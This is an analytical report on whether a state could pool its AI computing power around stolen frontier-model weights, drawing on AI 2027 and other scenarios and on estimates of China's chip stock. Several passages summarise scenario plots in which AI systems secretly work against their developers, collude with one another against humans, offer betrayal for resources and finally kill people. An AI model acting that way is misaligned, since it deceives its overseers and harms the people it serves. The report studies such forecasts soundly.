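# State pooling of national AI computing power around a stolen frontier model

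## What does it mean to pool a country's computing power around a stolen model?

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of an architecture, which sets the order of its calculations, and weights, the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights step by step, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model does its tasks well. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for months and produces a file. For the most advanced models, called frontier models, the file is terabytes in size. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips and train it further.

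Pooling means bringing computing power held by many owners under one plan of use. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China steals the best American model and pools its own chips and researchers around it. A thief's reasons for doing both depend on what the stolen file does and doesn't include.

### What the thief gets

Running a frontier model costs far less than training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only chips to run it on and knowledge of its architecture, which they might work out from the structure of the weights. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict the stolen copy, and the thief can retrain it for other purposes.

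Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast the theft of a model's weights with the theft of a company's methods. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while stolen methods help build the next model and later ones, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Methods are also harder to locate in one place, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and what staff remember. Access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but a thief who has only the weights still lacks the training code, the data, the software that runs the model efficiently and the people who know which experiments failed.

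In practice the gap in know-how may be narrower than that, because a state that can copy terabytes from guarded servers has probably been stealing smaller things for years. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) measures the theft of research secrets in kilobytes a month, compared with about two terabytes for a set of weights, and estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies keep up with research secrets and occasionally steal code long before they go after the weights.

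Spies can steal a model, but not the chips it runs on or the power stations that supply them. A single theft also doesn't provide later versions of the model. In AI 2027, the robbed company updates its model every day, so the stolen copy starts falling behind immediately. The thief can train it further, but only on chips it already has.

### Research speed-up

The stolen model in the scenario is an automated researcher, meaning it can do much of the work of AI research. The research speed-up measures its value, as the number of times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of 3, a year's worth of algorithmic progress without AI help takes four months. AI 2027 calls the same quantity the AI R&D progress multiplier.

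It is easy to read too much into this number. It already includes the time that experiments take, so a model that writes code a hundred times faster than a person may give a speed-up far below 100. It compares two rates of progress, and the faster one may not last, because a project that moves quickly also reaches diminishing returns quickly. It also covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of current AI progress by the scenario's estimate. The other half comes from using more computing power. If the two halves simply add, a speed-up of 3 doubles the overall pace.

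Nor does the speed-up travel with the weights. The same file on a tenth of the chips supports fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments.

### Why chips become the scarce input

Skilled researchers are hard to find and slow to train. Once a model can do their work, a laboratory can add a researcher by running another copy, which takes chip time. Labour, previously a separate input, then draws on the same supply of computing power as the rest of the laboratory's work.

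In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked through an example with 1,000 large chips of a kind he expected in 2027, built for inference (running a finished model). The model has 10 trillion weights and fills 5 terabytes of memory. If each chip holds its own instance of the model and serves as many copies as fit, the 1,000 chips support 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). If the operator instead spreads each instance over ten chips and serves only ten copies from it, there are 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy thinks thirty times faster, but total output falls to about a fifteenth, so a project that wants this speed needs far more chips to produce the same output.

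The copies also need computing power for experiments, because an idea about how to train a better model is of little use until it is tested on chips. Dean therefore has the leading company use only 6% of its computing power to run automated researchers even in late 2027, since running more would leave too little for their experiments. AI 2027 describes the same limit with its first model that codes better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but its research becomes only four times as fast.

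Dean divides the leading company's computing power as follows.

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating artificial training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running automated researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these shares a best guess, and his 2024 figure for experiments looks too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went on experiments, artificial data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training took 22.6% and 12.3%. These categories don't exactly match Dean's, because Denain and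 Wu count the training of unreleased models as exploration. Still, experiments and other exploratory work seem to have used a lot of computing power well before anyone automated the researchers' work.

A follower who learns what works can skip much of the exploration, and a thief can learn a great deal of this at once from a stolen model. Denain and Wu found only weak support for this saving in their data, which cover just three companies. MiniMax fits the idea, but Z.ai does not. To get beyond the stolen model's level, the thief has to explore as the victim does, with whatever chips are available.

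The computing power used to run automated researchers, which is small in Dean's table, has also begun to grow substantially. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been roughly doubling each month.

Serving customers is the one large use of computing power that a state could cut without directly slowing research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and half to serve users. A project that did not need revenue could in principle use the second half for research too, although this would affect users and the firms that depend on them.

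### Counting chips

AI chips differ so much in power that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, at its rated peak, by the same figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Dean's conversion differs in detail but also uses rated processing performance.

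The unit works best for comparing capacity to train models. Running a model depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so the rating can mislead there. The inference chip in Dean's example counts as 100 H100s by processing performance but 200 by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's data series shows a similar gap in real hardware. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The rating can also overstate the thief's capacity. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak rating as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assume that it gets less done.

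A stock of chips also differs from a share of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100e, or 10% to 15% of the chips then working worldwide. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its stock in a year, but the world's total had tripled, so its share rose by only about a third. The stock determines how many copies of a model a project can run and how large a model it can train. The share is a better measure of whether the project is gaining on its rivals. A country with a constant share of a fast-growing total can add many chips every year without getting closer to the leaders.

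Companies that own chips do not always use them themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent nearly all the computing power they use. Google owns a huge stock of chips, but Epoch AI's best guess is that its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses slightly under half of it, with the rest going to cloud customers and other internal work. The computing power available for frontier research is therefore less than the national total, and much of what pooling could add would come from chips now used for other work.

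Finally, no chip does useful work at its rated peak. Utilisation is the fraction of rated performance that a real workload achieves. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 30% utilisation, the rate behind Dean's annual budgets, a million of them would take under 19 hours to perform the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations used to train GPT-4. At 15%, they would take 37 hours. Halving utilisation slows the work as much as losing half the chips, so a pool that adds chips can still end up with less usable computing power if it runs them badly. Utilisation also varies a good deal by task, and Dean assumes about 10% for serving customers.

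### Four degrees of pooling

People use "pooling" for arrangements that have little in common, and it helps to give each a name.

With *shared ideas*, firms tell one another what they have learned but keep their own chips. The push in AI 2027 starts this way, with a mechanism for Chinese AI companies to exchange information. This saves firms from repeating each other's experiments, which use a lot of computing power. But the largest training run is still limited to what the firm with the most chips can run on its own.

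With *rented capacity*, owners rent their chips to whoever pays. Even rivals already do this. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e and belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. A state can sponsor a marketplace for renting chips, and China's national computing network, which connects data centres across the country, is an attempt at one. Such a marketplace puts idle chips to use but doesn't rank users, so anyone running a stolen model would have to bid for computing time against companies running video recommendations and chatbots.

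With *directed chips*, the state directs most new hardware to one user, and existing owners keep the chips they are already running. When the national stock is growing fast, this can give one site a large share of it within a year. Suppose the stock grows by a factor *g* in a year and the state sends a fraction *d* of the new chips to one site. Leaving aside chips that wear out, the site holds *d*(1 − 1/*g*) of the national stock at the end of the year. If *d* is 80%, roughly the figure in AI 2027, and the stock triples, as the world's did in 2025, the site ends the year with 53% of the total. At the 2.25-fold yearly growth that Dean forecast for the world, it ends with 44%. If growth slows to 30% a year, it gets 18%, and a government that wanted a larger share quickly would have to start taking chips from their current owners.

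In a *single project*, one organisation has authority over most of the country's usable AI chips, its leading researchers and the weights. It can stop other work, move staff, and use all its chips for one training run or one set of experiments. How much computing power it controls depends on the commandable share, the fraction of the country's AI computing power that the state can in practice move to the project. This share can be well below 100%, because some chips are in small or remote data centres, some belong to foreigners, and some do work that a government would not dare to interrupt.

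Shared ideas and rented capacity would help a country's AI industry with or without a theft, and neither commits a large number of chips to one stolen model. The argument about whether a thief could catch up therefore concerns directed chips and the single project.

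## What do the published forecasts describe?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible. In AI Futures Project's web edition, they also mention about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out such events, and feedback from more than 100 people.

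AI 2027 presents its forecast through the end of 2026 as more reliable than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development, and the paper estimates that progress could then be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. China begins pooling computing power in the earlier, more certain period, but the theft and its consequences come in 2027 or later.

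### The pool comes before the theft

By mid-2026 in the AI 2027 scenario, China has 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's stock has doubled in a year. Of the 1.5 million H100e it added, 800,000 come from two million Huawei 910C chips, 450,000 (30%) from 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s, and 250,000 from about a million weaker chips that China can import legally.

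The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, who has long preferred factories to software companies, commits fully to AI and starts to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state also founds a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing and offices. The collective now uses almost 50% of China's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ.

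The 50% figure would amount to a little under 1.5 million H100e, but at first the companies share only ideas and continue their existing work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and split tasks between their data centres, so that one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. The CDZ has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world but won't have the chips to use that power for at least a year.

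Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the collective gets "only" half of the chips because the rest are running services throughout the economy, especially recommendation systems for websites and social networks, and many of them sit in small clusters far apart. Some new chips also go elsewhere, because companies have already placed large orders for other purposes and don't want to give everything to a national effort. By the end of the year, however, the CDZ's share of new chips passes 90%. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say what overcomes the companies' reluctance in those six months, though the growth of the pool depends on it.

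Pooling doesn't stop DeepCent from falling behind, since its weaker models give its researchers less help. China's intelligence agencies therefore step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. The leadership has to choose between stealing OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal.

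In the story, China gets a more capable model by waiting to steal one. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster when it is new, and its later versions double the pace. Agent-2, which OpenBrain has by January 2027 and China steals in February, triples it.

By then the CDZ holds 40% of China's AI computing power, or 2 million H100e drawing 2 gigawatts, which implies a national stock of 5 million H100e. The 40% is a little high given the story's other numbers. AI 2027 calculates it by assigning the CDZ 80% of the chips China has gained since early 2026, but China only starts sending 80% of new chips there in the middle of that year, when it already has 3 million H100e. If 80% to 90% of the 2 million H100e added after that went to the CDZ, it would have 1.6 to 1.8 million, or 32% to 36% of the national stock. To reach 40%, the state would also have to move some existing chips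 there.

### What the theft changes

The American President answers the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage, because the CDZ has cut its outside connections and isolated its internal systems from one another. In this scenario, early pooling helps protect the thief from attack, apart from any effect on research speed, because many of the chips that will run the stolen model are already inside one well-guarded site.

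In the forecast, China sends close to 100% of its new chips to the CDZ over the following months. In 2026, some chips stayed out of the pool because they were busy or far away. By August 2027, the project instead leaves out sites without strong security because it fears further attacks by American hackers.

| | Mid-2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock | 3M H100e | about 5M H100e | about 8.3M H100e |
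| China's share of the world's AI computing power | 12% | not given | 10% |
| Share of China's stock in the CDZ | site just founded | 40% | 60% |
| CDZ chips and power | few chips yet | 2M H100e, 2 GW | 5M H100e, 4 GW |
| DeepCent's position | six months behind | has just stolen Agent-2 | two months behind |

The table's national stocks for 2027 follow from the size of the CDZ and its share of the country's chips. In August, DeepCent uses another 15% of the country's chips, outside the CDZ, for less sensitive work, which brings its total to 75%. In the scenario's main text, however, "almost all" of China's computing power works for DeepCent.

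China's stock of AI computing power nearly triples between mid-2026 and August 2027, but its share of the world total falls from 12% to 10%. At mid-2026 the DeepCent-led collective has just under 6% of the world total, at least on paper. By August 2027 it has 75% of China's computing power, or 7.5% of the world total. More than a year of nationalisation has raised its share by less than two percentage points. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%.

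DeepCent has by now trained the stolen Agent-2 further, but is working at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Its AI speeds up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. OpenBrain's factor was 10 in June, which fits the two-month lag.

The theft and the pool have shortened DeepCent's lag from six months in mid-2026 to two, but the gap in research has grown. As OpenBrain's speed-up rises from 10 to 25, two months of its work equal between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress by researchers without AI help. At its early-2026 speed-up of 1.5, six months of work equalled nine months of such progress. DeepCent would presumably be much further behind without the theft and the pool.

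American investigators catch the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain in August, after China has received the design of the next model (Agent-3) and the plans for Agent-4. Without new secrets, DeepCent has to train its own models under tighter American export controls on chips. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. Others urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

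### DeepCent in the two endings

The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it, and that it is secretly working against them.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. DeepCent is three months behind by November, and the General Secretary, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses. DeepCent's next model, DeepCent-2, is mildly superhuman by early 2028 but has goals of its own, and it reaches an agreement with OpenBrain's model against the humans on both sides. In 2029 the two governments accept a joint successor to their AIs, supposedly to keep the peace, and in 2030 it kills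 almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had sped up its AI research 70-fold, and returns to a more transparent model that gives a 20-fold speed-up. By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up because OpenBrain stopped to retrain its model. China does not catch up at any other point in either ending.

Parity doesn't last. The American government has by then given OpenBrain the use of rival companies' chips, so it has five times DeepCent's computing power. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% and later by 40%. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute part of this slowdown to centralisation. The CDZ is easier to guard than scattered sites, but it is a single point of failure, so DeepCent has to work more cautiously and build in more checks. By February 2028 OpenBrain's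 speed-up is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned too, but it can't spare the months that OpenBrain spent on the problem, so it picks a quick method, which fails. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources of space. Two years later, China's AI systems sabotage the crackdown on pro-democracy protests, and the Communist Party loses power.

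China loses in both endings of AI 2027, and its own AI betrays it each time. The misalignment of DeepCent's AI is a separate assumption from the theft and the pooling of compute, so a reader who thinks alignment will be easy could accept the story up to August 2027 and still expect a different outcome for China.

### Why the authors expect America to stay ahead

In a blog post titled *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained the reasoning by comparing shares of the world's advanced computing power. At the time, Google had about 15%, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%. The group thinks what counts is how much of this power a single project can use, so China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its chips better than America did.

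The post estimates that China has 15% of the world's computing power, somewhat more than the scenario's 12%, and describes China gathering two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world's total, into one project. The project would have more than ten times the computing power DeepSeek had, although the gain would be smaller compared with a Chinese company that had more chips. The group expects the leading American company to have 15% to 20% of the world's computing power by 2026–2027, because companies are more likely to concentrate their chips than to spread them out.

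On these figures, even perfect pooling wouldn't put China ahead. If the state commanded every chip in the country, its project would have 15%, only the low end of the range for the American leader. Pooling would reduce China's deficit from hopeless to moderate, but to overtake, it would also need more chips, better algorithms or a rival that slows down.

### Other scenarios

Ten months before AI 2027 appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could take both their methods and their weights. He thought China could compete by stealing algorithms and building power plants and data centres faster than America. But the single project in his forecast is American, and he expected the US government to draw the leading laboratories into it by 2027 or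 2028, partly to protect them from spies.

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* is a reply to AI 2027 that keeps most of its technical assumptions and changes the politics. Its author doesn't consider it the most likely future. In the scenario, China is short of chips and invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it from China. New factories of that size will take more than four years to build. China pools its available resources to overtake America, while the American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself.

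By early 2027 in this story, Chinese hackers can easily steal weights and technical breakthroughs from American laboratories, whose researchers are mostly unconcerned. DeepCent has also trained a strong model of its own, A1, in a run that took most of its servers more than 90 days. China now has a small edge. Thousands of copies of A1 think so much alike that they work more like ten extremely fast researchers, and they give a threefold speed-up. By late 2027, a lack of chips has slowed progress to a crawl on both sides. Much of what happens depends on the technical assumption that the copies think alike, although the story is supposed to differ from AI 2027 mainly in its politics.

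Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027, published another scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), in November 2025. He called it a very central story of how he expects AI to develop, but warned that he had spent only three days on it. In January 2033 of the scenario, American companies first build a model that codes better than any human. The story then branches according to how fast AI improves from there.

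In the fast branch, Chinese spies pass on the exact algorithms and code behind the new model. China still can't easily reproduce it, because the American company trained it for over six months on vast amounts of data from its users. China considers stealing the weights to avoid repeating that training, but the company guards its development sites well. China has good access only to the data centres around the world that serve customers, and the model hasn't reached them yet. By the end of the summer the company has an AI far more intelligent than any human, and eventually loses control of it.

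In the slow branch, AI learns mainly from the work it does for users. This takes time and favours the country with more chips, robots and researchers. China has already caught up with the best foreign chipmaking machines. Its output of AI chips grows eightfold in three years, while the West's grows fourfold, and Chinese companies pay $500 for an H100e, while American companies pay $2,500. America turns to sabotage, and China blockades Taiwan, which cuts the flow of new chips to America by 40%. In 2035 China builds the first superintelligence, four months ahead of America, and keeps control of it.

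| Scenario | Theft of weights | Pooling | Share of national computing power pooled | Who ends ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Once, in February 2027 | China, from mid-2026 | Almost 50%, later 75% | Misaligned AI in one ending, America in the other |
| Aschenbrenner | A standing danger | America, by 2027 or 2028 | Not given | Open |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Easy for China by early 2027 | China, from late 2026 | Not given | China has an edge, then both stall |
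| romeo, fast branch | China considers it | Not described | Not given | America, until it loses control of its AI |
| romeo, slow branch | None | China, "already centralized" | Not given | China |

In every one of these scenarios where China both steals a model and pools its chips, the pooling starts before the theft, because the leadership fears falling behind or runs short of chips. A government that starts early can have a site, a power supply and a chain of command ready when the weights arrive, rather than having to build them while the stolen model goes out of date. The forecasts therefore describe an easier case for the thief than one where pooling starts only after the theft.

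China wins outright only in romeo's slow branch, where it steals no weights and makes more chips than the West. That branch mentions centralisation in only one line of its summary, without explaining when or how it happened, and the story still has several Chinese AI companies. In the scenarios that combine theft with pooling, China runs short of chips.

Anthropic puts similar weight on chips in its outlook on AI leadership to 2028. It calls them the most important ingredient for developing AI and considers American export controls very successful. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories that these controls hold back, so it has an interest in this view.

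The agreement among the scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Dean helped to write AI 2027 and the "Optimistic" timeline borrows most of AI 2027's premises. Only AI 2027 gives figures for the share of a country's chips that the state pools, so those figures rest on one small group's judgement.

### What the authors have revised

The notes that the AI Futures Project added to the web edition in 2025 are about dates. In July the authors made their median forecast for an AI that codes better than any human 1.5 years later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that when they published, 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their medians were somewhat later. A December note gives 2030 as the median that one of them, Eli Lifland, had at the time for the coding milestone. None of these notes changes the figures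 for China's chips, the CDZ or DeepCent.

Later dates could still change China's prospects. In AI 2027, China fills its Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) with smuggled chips, weaker chips imported legally and Huawei chips because it has no time to develop anything better. With several more years, China's own factories would matter more. romeo similarly gives America the advantage if AI improves quickly, because America starts with more computing power, and China the advantage if improvement is slow.

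In his 2032 story, the Chinese state also reacts differently when it realises how far behind it is. In AI 2027, it realises this in mid-2026 and gathers chips and researchers around DeepCent. In the 2032 story, it realises this at the end of 2026, after Chinese companies have struggled with the domestic chips the state pushed them to use. The government then triples its yearly spending on the chip industry, from about $40 billion to $120 billion, and backs a group of national champions in chip design, manufacturing and equipment. The story describes no equivalent of the CDZ.

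Dean has since become less optimistic about China's chipmaking. In the story, China mass-produces chips in 2027 with its own version of an older generation of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and in 2031 with the most advanced kind. After talking to experts, he lowered his estimate of the chance that China will move that fast from 50% to about 30%. If he is right, China would depend for longer on imports, smuggling and weaker domestic chips, and the branch in which China wins becomes less likely.

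### How Chinese-language media retold the story

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, most of them from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the report was published. Readers in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though the Communist Party loses power in one of its endings. Many of the Chinese retellings left out China's role in the scenario.

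The most prominent article appeared on Sina Finance, a financial news site, and The Paper, a news outlet that operates under Chinese regulation. Its timeline skips from early 2026 to late 2026 and then to March 2027, omitting the founding of the CDZ and the theft. It also has OpenBrain create Agent-2 in March 2027, a month after China steals the model in the original. A user on the video site Bilibili posted part of a long interview with two of the scenario's authors, but the excerpt stops before the sections on nationalisation and the race with China.

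Smaller outlets kept more of the story. The blogger Liu Wei described both the consolidation of Chinese research and the theft of the weights, using the nickname "East Big" for China. He also described DeepCent as a new company founded in mid-2026, but in the original the state builds its project around an existing company. Another blogger covered the theft and Taiwan in a post labeled science fiction, which had 24 readers two weeks later. A post on Tencent News included the line about China waking up in mid-2026, with a joke that it had done so ahead of schedule.

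The liveliest discussion of the forecast was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread drew about 155,000 views. Many commenters objected to China's role as the villain. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy.

The study suggests watching censorship of such material for signs of how seriously Beijing takes advanced AI. If the state came to see the technology as a matter of national security, it might block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow fewer versions of the story at home and issue an official one of its own. The evidence from April 2025, nine items from a few days, is too thin to show how seriously Beijing takes AI. Outsiders don't know whether writers, editors or officials made the cuts, and most of the posts had so few readers that censors may have ignored them. The items show which parts of the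 story Chinese writers found risky to repeat, but they are very weak evidence of whether the government was planning anything like the CDZ.

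## How much computing power does each side have, and who holds it?

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in mid-2026, or 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its actual share at the end of 2025 was just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100e out of about 20 million worldwide. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling.

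Epoch AI uses revenue, prices and published volumes to estimate how many chips each maker has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. For China, it relies mainly on reported revenue from the chips Nvidia designed for that market, and it assigns every Huawei chip to Chinese customers. The 5% figure therefore covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese companies bought openly. It omits smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, and chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

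### From 5% to 15%

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds the missing categories and estimates that China has 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Chips counted as China's, end of 2025 | H100e | Running total | Share of 20M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 0.46M | 2% |
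| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.16M | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 200,000 | 1.36M | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1.8M | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 2.8M | 14% |

The first two rows come close to Epoch AI's total because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100e. With that figure, the chips inside China come to 2 million H100e (10% of the world's), and the total with rented chips comes to 3 million (15%). Most of the gap between 5% and 15% depends on which chips are counted as China's.

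AI 2027's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's computing power is one of the broader counts. Dean estimated that China used 14% at the end of 2024. He counted as Chinese all the chips of the country's four biggest technology companies, plus half of the chips in the "rest of the world", because so many of those are in Malaysia and Singapore.

Some other estimates of China's share are high because they measure electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe, gives China 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, using the same Epoch AI data. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power.

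In the companion article, ChinaTalk also tried to estimate the total from the number of chips China's AI services need. It put that need at 237,000 H100e running around the clock for chatbots, business software, recommendations, video and surveillance. If installed chips are busy 55% of the time, that takes 431,000 H100e, and training raises the figure by 128,000 to about 558,000. The article then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

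The match with the first count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be working. It is 1.9 million if 30% are working and 5.6 million if 10% are. If the low share is even roughly right, a government could pool many chips without interrupting any services. They wouldn't all be available at once, because some of the idle chips are in transit, being installed or between training runs.

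A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (each 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so this would be about 1.6 million H100e if officials count 16-bit operations. That total falls between Epoch AI's narrow count and the estimates that include smuggling.

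A single project on Chinese soil would draw on the chips inside the country, however they got there. The best estimate of that stock at the end of 2025 is 1.8 to 2 million H100 equivalents, though uncertainty about smuggling alone could shift it by several hundred thousand either way.

### Who holds China's chips

No public source divides this stock by company. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together and has left the breakdown for later. The closest substitute is the Chinese business magazine Caijing's breakdown of 2024 spending, which appears in ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained*.

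| Builders of computing centres | Spending in 2024 | Share of these three |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | over 130 billion yuan | 54% |
| State telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom) | 84.5 billion yuan | 35% |
| Local governments and state-owned firms | at least 27.5 billion yuan, January to October | 11% |

On these figures, organisations that the state already owns or runs did nearly half the spending. That probably overstates their share of the chips, because the list omits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a very large buyer of computing power, and because the money also pays for buildings and ordinary servers. But Caijing's figures for local governments are very incomplete, which pushes the estimate down. Dean's forecast doesn't settle the state's share either. The only Chinese owners he named were ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which he gave 9% of the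 world's computing power at the end of 2024. He expected smuggled chips to go to other Chinese buyers, whom he did not list.

Even less is known about smaller laboratories. ChinaTalk's estimate of training needs assumes five large companies, ten middle-sized laboratories and five state or military users, which together need only 128,000 H100e. They need China's best chips, such as the H800 and smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If the estimate is right, a state seeking training hardware would have to deal with perhaps twenty organisations.

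The largest item in ChinaTalk's count is compute rented outside China, which it estimates at a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate includes a guess at undiscovered capacity. The largest known piece is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100e were available to rent commercially from all providers, which sets a very loose upper limit on the amount China could be renting.

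These overseas chips are more important than a count of them would show. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), drawing on interviews at a Shanghai conference in July, found that training of China's frontier models still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips that companies accessed through partners abroad. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The interviews support a reader who objected that distance from China shouldn't matter much when the chips doing the training are all in one place. The reader thought Chinese rules on exporting data were a likelier obstacle.

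The Chinese government can tell ByteDance what to run on the chips it rents in Johor, but it can't seize the data center. The owner can cut off service, and the American government can press it to do so. Running a stolen American model there would also mean copying its weights onto machines that outsiders control. An estimate of the computing power available to a project built around stolen weights should therefore exclude the rented chips. They make up more than a third of the computing power Chinese companies use and much of the capacity on which those companies train their best models.

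### Where China's new chips come from

Legal imports used to supply most of China's good AI chips. Before October 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, and for a year after that they bought slightly weakened versions of the A100 and H100. When Washington tightened its controls again, Nvidia designed the H20, and China bought about 1.5 million of them before the American government restricted sales in April 2025. Those H20s add up to only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because each has about 15% of an H100's processing performance. They are much better at running models than you would expect from that total, because they have fast memory.

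Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted the imports itself. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200, while ChinaTalk described orders for it as in regulatory limbo. Approving these sales could increase China's stock of computing power faster than its own factories can. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so a million of them would add more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. China has already bought more than a million H20s.

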